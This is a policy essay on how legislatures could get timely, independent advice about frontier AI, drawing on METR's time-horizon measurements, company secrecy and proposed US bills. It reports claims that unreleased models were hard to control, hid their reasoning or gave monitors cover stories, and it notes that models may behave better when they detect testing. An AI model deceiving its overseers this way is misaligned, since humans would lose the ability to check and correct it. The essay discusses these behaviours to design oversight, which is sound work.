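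Delegated powers are the quickest to use. A legislature sets the aim and lets a regulator choose the numbers and the tests. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI draft as "built to adapt as the technology changes". But a regulator that can tighten a rule in weeks can usually loosen it as fast, and CAISI belongs to a department whose head the president appoints. American drafters also have to be explicit about an agency's powers. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so CAISI could lose in court if Congress left its powers vague. A sensible compromise would be for the statute to set a minimum standard that the regulator may raise but not lower. Leaving stronger state laws in place has a similar effect.

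A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have created a federal testing programme, according to the text on congress.wiki. It would then have required a plan recommending standards, licensing or other oversight based on the results. The plan would also have had to analyse tests for scheming, self-replication and the ability to automate AI development. Gathering evidence before setting rules is close to what both sides of the argument about evidence say they want. The bill's weakness is that Congress would have had to pass another law to put most of the recommendations into effect.

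The SAFE AI draft would give the regulator its powers in a single law, but many would not take effect immediately. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, while most of the other measures would start after 18 months, which is several generations of models at the present pace. The secretary could halt only a model they knew about, and for those 18 months that knowledge would depend on what companies chose to disclose and what state laws required them to report.

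## How would these methods have to change for frontier AI?

Frontier AI models improve while advisers are still writing about them, and the companies that build them keep much of the best evidence to themselves. Parliamentary offices have faced both problems before. Members of Congress complained that OTA's studies were slow, and the Pentagon withheld three chapters of one on missile defence. Both problems were milder in that case, because the physics hardly changed in the two years a study took, and the officials who kept the secrets worked for a government that Congress funded.

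### How old is advice when it arrives?

If some measure of AI ability doubles every *d* months and advice takes *m* months to prepare, then by the time legislators read the advice, the best models will score 2^(m/d) times as high on that measure as the best models did when the advisers started. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, used to estimate a doubling time of about four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports an estimate of about 3.6 months after METR's update of 20 November 2026.

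| Kind of advice | Time to prepare | If ability doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full study by OTA | 24 months | 64 times further on | 102 times |
| Citizens' panel | 6 months | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| POST briefing, at its quickest | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Two-week answer | half a month | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

What doubles is the "time horizon", roughly the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measured this before the update:

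1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and works out a typical time from the attempts that succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long an agent works on it, and agents usually finish in a fraction of the time a person needs. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

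Faisal reports that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week. Multiplying that by 102 gives roughly two years of one person's work. Parliaments should not plan around this figure, because it assumes that the trend will continue for another two years. Small errors also grow over a long study. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reran METR's calculation in several ways and found that the doubling time never moved by as much as 10 per cent. But a 10 per cent error in the doubling time would put the two-year multiple anywhere from 67 to 170, and the six-month multiple only between 2.9 and 3.6, so readers of a long study cannot tell how out of date it is.

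METR's tasks are better defined than most work. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can usually mark the result. The November update added tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

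In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks forecasters have relied far too much on the time horizon. He compares extrapolations from it with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This is a good reason to doubt that a model with a one-week horizon can replace an employee for a week. It is a weaker defence of slow advice, because even if ability at real work doubled only every eight months, it would grow eightfold in the time a two-year study took to reach members.

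The calculation applies only to advice that depends on what models can do. Judgements about who should answer for a dangerous experiment, or how much risk a company may impose on other people, don't go out of date every 3.6 months. The Warnock committee's 14-day limit outlived several generations of laboratory technique because it rested on a view about embryos and a number of days that anyone could count. Parliaments can therefore keep using slow methods for such judgements, but they have to get facts about the latest model from someone who can answer in weeks.

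### What an office outside the companies cannot see

Quick answers are of little use if they describe the wrong models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of its November update, presents evidence from public models. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, an office that studies public models starts three months behind. Its two-week answer then describes models that are behind the true frontier by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.1, and secrecy causes far more of the delay than writing does.

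The gap between unreleased and public models is real, though outsiders can't measure it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

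Her sources are anonymous, and some may be trying to win an internal argument by going to the press. But in the replies she quotes, neither company denies that the stronger models exist. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic had also publicly demonstrated one such model, when a mathematician there used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

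The best view any outsider has had of this hidden work came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic showed METR measurements from several stages of training, test scores for internal models, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

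METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Someone working only from public models would have been less likely to notice the change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), who thinks AI development is close to disaster, points out in the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He writes that one could argue from the public models alone that there had been a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

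Readers of METR's assessment could not check most of its reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a respectable reason, which people who want AI development to slow down should share. But members of a parliament who read the published version have to take its central finding on trust, much as George Miller's colleagues had to take a great deal on trust in 1963.

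Anthropic's own publications were no substitute. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a version it did not publish. Its best estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The versions differ little numerically, but for a legislator deciding whether to act this year, a speedup that has possibly already reached 2 is quite different from one that has not.

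In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Although METR had exceptional access, it published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it described, and the time horizon doubles in about that time.

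### Which rights would help

METR had access because Anthropic granted it, and another company may refuse. A parliamentary office would need a right of access that doesn't depend on the company's consent.

On paper, the 1972 Act gave OTA subpoena power. Its board could demand documents and witnesses by majority vote, and the Act did not limit this power to government agencies. Because the parties had equal numbers on the board, neither could use it alone. Congress never repealed the Act, but the board now has no members, so it cannot issue subpoenas. Congressional committees can, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that they subpoena Anthropic. He wants Congress to see METR's full report and whatever else the company knows.

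A subpoena would have let a committee read the private version of the August report. But understanding such documents takes technical expertise, which is a reason to give subpoena power to an office with technical staff or to a committee that can borrow them. A company could also fight the subpoena in court until the information is no longer useful.

Documents reveal only what a company has already found out. To learn more, an office needs the right to have independent testers examine models before release, including models used only inside the company. METR says its time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks each, including time to set up access and fix faults. An office with a two-week deadline would therefore usually need a standing arrangement with testers whose equipment already works with each company's systems. The 1972 Act barred OTA from running its own test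 facilities, so a revived office would need either a change in the law or a partner such as CAISI, the federal testing body.

The right to publish matters almost as much. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. That is a useful minimum, since readers then know that something is missing. A parliament could reasonably ask for better terms. The company would have to justify each redaction on grounds listed in the law, such as the risk of helping someone copy the model, and a committee with members from both parties would decide.

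More access also increases the risk of leaks. An office that held the training methods of several frontier companies would be an obvious target for spies, and one leak could speed up every competitor. Testers can reduce this risk by examining most of the material on the companies' premises and taking away only their conclusions, as long as those conclusions are detailed enough for legislators to base a vote on.

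Governments may get access to frontier models without sharing it with parliaments. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models on the European market and evaluate the models itself. STOA, the European Parliament's assessment panel, has no such power. It would have to ask the Commission for the results, leaving Parliament with the same dependence on the executive that led Congress to create OTA.

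### One legislature among many

Most countries have no frontier developer. Their parliaments can set conditions for selling a model to their citizens, but they can't easily inspect one that a foreign company keeps for itself. The Austrian and Danish parliaments, for example, could buy excellent advice about unreleased models and still have no developer to summon for questioning.

Even the US Congress has limited room to hold back a technology when other countries can continue developing it. When it stopped paying for a supersonic airliner, Britain and France carried on with Concorde, and Americans suffered injured pride at worst. A rival that carried on with frontier AI might gain a military advantage. Representative Michael McCaul estimated in July that China was three to five months behind. If the 60-to-90-day waiting period some have proposed delayed American companies for its full length,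 and China did not wait, they would lose between 40 per cent and all of that lead.

This limits how much delay one country can impose by itself, but it is a weak objection to inspection, which takes little of a developer's time. Companies have an interest in saying that their rivals are close, so nobody should simply take their word for it, and an office could usefully examine the claim. Legislatures could also agree to ask their developers the same questions and share the answers, leaving out trade secrets. EPTA already connects 24 bodies, but China's legislature is not a member, and an exchange among European parliaments would cover few of the leading models.

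### Proposals before Congress

In the last week of October 2026, Representative Mark Takano, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 10946, a bill to rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Republican Jay Obernolte and three other Democrats joined him. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the bill would require answers to members' questions within two weeks. The new office would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service. Its staff might include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year.

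The deadline addresses the complaint that OTA's reports arrived too late, and the duty to coordinate guards against the charge of duplication that Republicans used against it in 1995. But a short deadline makes it harder to produce credible advice. The Federation of American Scientists cites work by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that advice influences decisions only if its users see it as relevant, credible and fair, and that efforts to improve one of these qualities usually damage the others. OTA's outside reviewers gave it credibility, and no office can consult 75 of them in two weeks. A sensible office would use that time to report what reviewers have already examined and to say plainly what it doesn't know.

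Short appointments suit a field that moves this fast. At a doubling every 3.6 months, models advance about tenfold on METR's measure during a one-year leave, so an expert who stayed for five years would need constant retraining. But a researcher on leave from an AI company will probably want to go back, and may be reluctant to embarrass a future employer. The office would need rules keeping these researchers off studies of their own companies, which would waste some of their expertise.

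Will reports that the bill names no funding, and that the latest request for such an office was $6 million, compared with OTA's $21.3 million in 1995, not adjusted for inflation. Six million dollars might pay for good short answers, but hardly for teams of testers as well. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, it will lapse, as similar bills have before.

The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a different draft from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, would strengthen GAO instead of reviving OTA. It would write GAO's science and technology office into law and authorise $13.4 million a year for it. Any member could ask the office for help, and at the start of each Congress it would tell every member which subjects it might study. Few ordinary members had used OTA, a real weakness that these provisions address.

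The draft also requires horizon scanning, lets the office's director start work without a request, and provides for classified briefings. These provisions would help with subjects members have never heard of, including some the government keeps secret. Experts could join for up to two years but could not disclose commercially valuable information. Congress would have to renew the office after ten years. It would base its decision on reports from the head of GAO and the office's own director, who would find it hard to recommend closing the office. A permanent place in law offers only modest protection anyway, as the experiences of OTA and the Danish Board of Technology show.

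Zach Graves and Daniel Schuman proposed a hybrid in *Science, Technology, & Democracy*, a paper Harvard's Ash Center published in 2020. GAO would keep building up its science team, and Congress would also have a separate, modernised descendant of OTA. This responds to Christopher Hill's complaint that auditors look back. It would also leave Congress with one source of advice if a hostile majority closed the other. The drawback is that the two offices would do some of the same work, which would revive the argument about duplication and make it harder to answer.

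The proposals concentrate on speed, demand and survival, and do much less about secrecy. The biotechnology commission's draft gives GAO no right to a company's documents or models, and Will's account of H.R. 10946 mentions no such right. If Takano's bill kept the subpoena clause from 1972, the new office would at least have a way to ask for them.

### An illustration: AI research without human approval

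The procedure below is an illustration, and no legislature has tried it. Suppose a US House committee has to decide whether companies may let AI systems do AI research without human approval. Such systems could find new training methods faster than people can, but they could also give the next model flaws that no one has looked for.

The committee has some reason to hurry. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a "superhuman AI researcher" as, roughly, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. After METR's assessment, all of them expected this to happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They wrote quickly and warned that their model might contain errors, and Naam's figures are a reason to expect it later. The committee doesn't need to decide who is right, because it can start in mid-January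 2027 and vote in mid-May, which would be in time on most forecasts.

| Weeks | Who acts | What the committee receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The committee fixes its question and the date of the vote, and demands documents | Company papers |
| 1–2 | Scanning staff at the technology office | A five-page memo |
| 2–12 | Verifiers inside the companies | Dated findings and a confidential annex |
| 3–14 | A lay panel of about 15 citizens | A public report |
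| 8 | A scenario workshop | A draft rule with alternatives |
| 15–16 | The technology office and the verifiers | An update on the newest models |
| 17–18 | The committee | A written reply to the panel, then a vote |

The scanning staff divide AI research into steps instead of ranking a hundred technologies. The steps include proposing an experiment, writing the code, running it, judging the result and choosing what to try next. For each step, the staff list the evidence on how well models do it, using published tests, incident reports and whatever employees are willing to tell them. In January 2027 the memo would probably report strong performance at coding and weaker performance at choosing a direction. It should also list what only the companies know, because the verifiers start with that list.

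The verifiers would find out what the AI systems are doing in practice. METR needed two and a half people for eleven weeks at one company, so examining five companies at once would take about a dozen people. The verifiers would ask how many training runs an AI system started last month, how many of those a person had approved, and how often that person said no. They would also test the companies' strongest internal models. Committee members could read the full findings in a secure room, and the public would get a summary that states what kind of evidence it omits.

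The scenario workshop works on what "approval" means in practice. Its members include company engineers, data-centre operators, security officials, independent researchers and critics of the companies. As in the Danish workshops on urban ecology, every scenario starts from the same facts and meets the same target. Here the target is that a person can stop any experiment in time. In two scenarios the company's own staff give approval, and in the others a licensed outsider does. The approver signs off either each experiment or a plan for the coming fortnight.

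Simple arithmetic would probably rule out some of these. If AI systems propose 5,000 experiments a day and ten people review them in eight-hour shifts, each reviewer has under a minute per experiment and would approve nearly everything. Reviewing a plan for a fortnight would give them time to think, but a vague plan would let the system do a lot of work the plan didn't mention. Reviewers would also depend on the system's own explanation of what it intends, and Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a cover story. The workshop would have to propose a check that doesn't rely on the explanation, such as having a different company's model examine the code.

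The lay panel gets a question that will not change by May: how sure must a company be that it can stop its AI researchers before it lets them work unsupervised, and who should decide whether it is sure enough? The panel questions people from the companies, their critics, and patients who hope faster research will produce a cure. The verifiers explain their public findings. The organisers should have a company and one of its critics agree on the background paper, because the paper for the Danish panel on environmental economics helped steer it towards one answer. Twelve weeks is short for a citizens' panel but within the usual range.

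By week 17 the committee would have a draft clause. It might bar covered developers from letting an AI system start a training run that changes a frontier model unless a named employee has approved a written plan for the run. A regulator could grant exceptions, which Germany's embryo law did not allow, and the clause would lapse after a year unless Congress renewed it. An inspector could compare signed plans with a data centre's records, much as an embryo inspector compares dates. The members would also have a two-page statement of facts no more than about two weeks old, and the panel's report with the committee's reply.

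If the House, the Senate and the president took another six months to act after the committee vote, models' ability would roughly triple by METR's measure. The technology office should therefore repeat its update before each vote. The clause regulates who approves a training run, without mentioning any level of ability, so that it would not need rewriting each time a new model appeared.

The procedure could fail in several ways. A company could refuse to open its records and delay the case in court for so long that the verifiers never see a current model. A dozen people with the right skills might be hard to hire, since the companies pay more. Even with full access, the verifiers could disagree. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it.

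A model that detects that it is being tested could behave better than it does in ordinary use, which would make the findings falsely reassuring. Companies might move the research to a subsidiary abroad, or treat signing the plans as a formality. Members who had already promised to support or oppose the industry could ignore both the workshop and the panel, as the Danish environmental policy group did in 2003. The committee might also not take up the question until an accident forced it to, and then no one would have time for any part of the procedure except the five-page memo.
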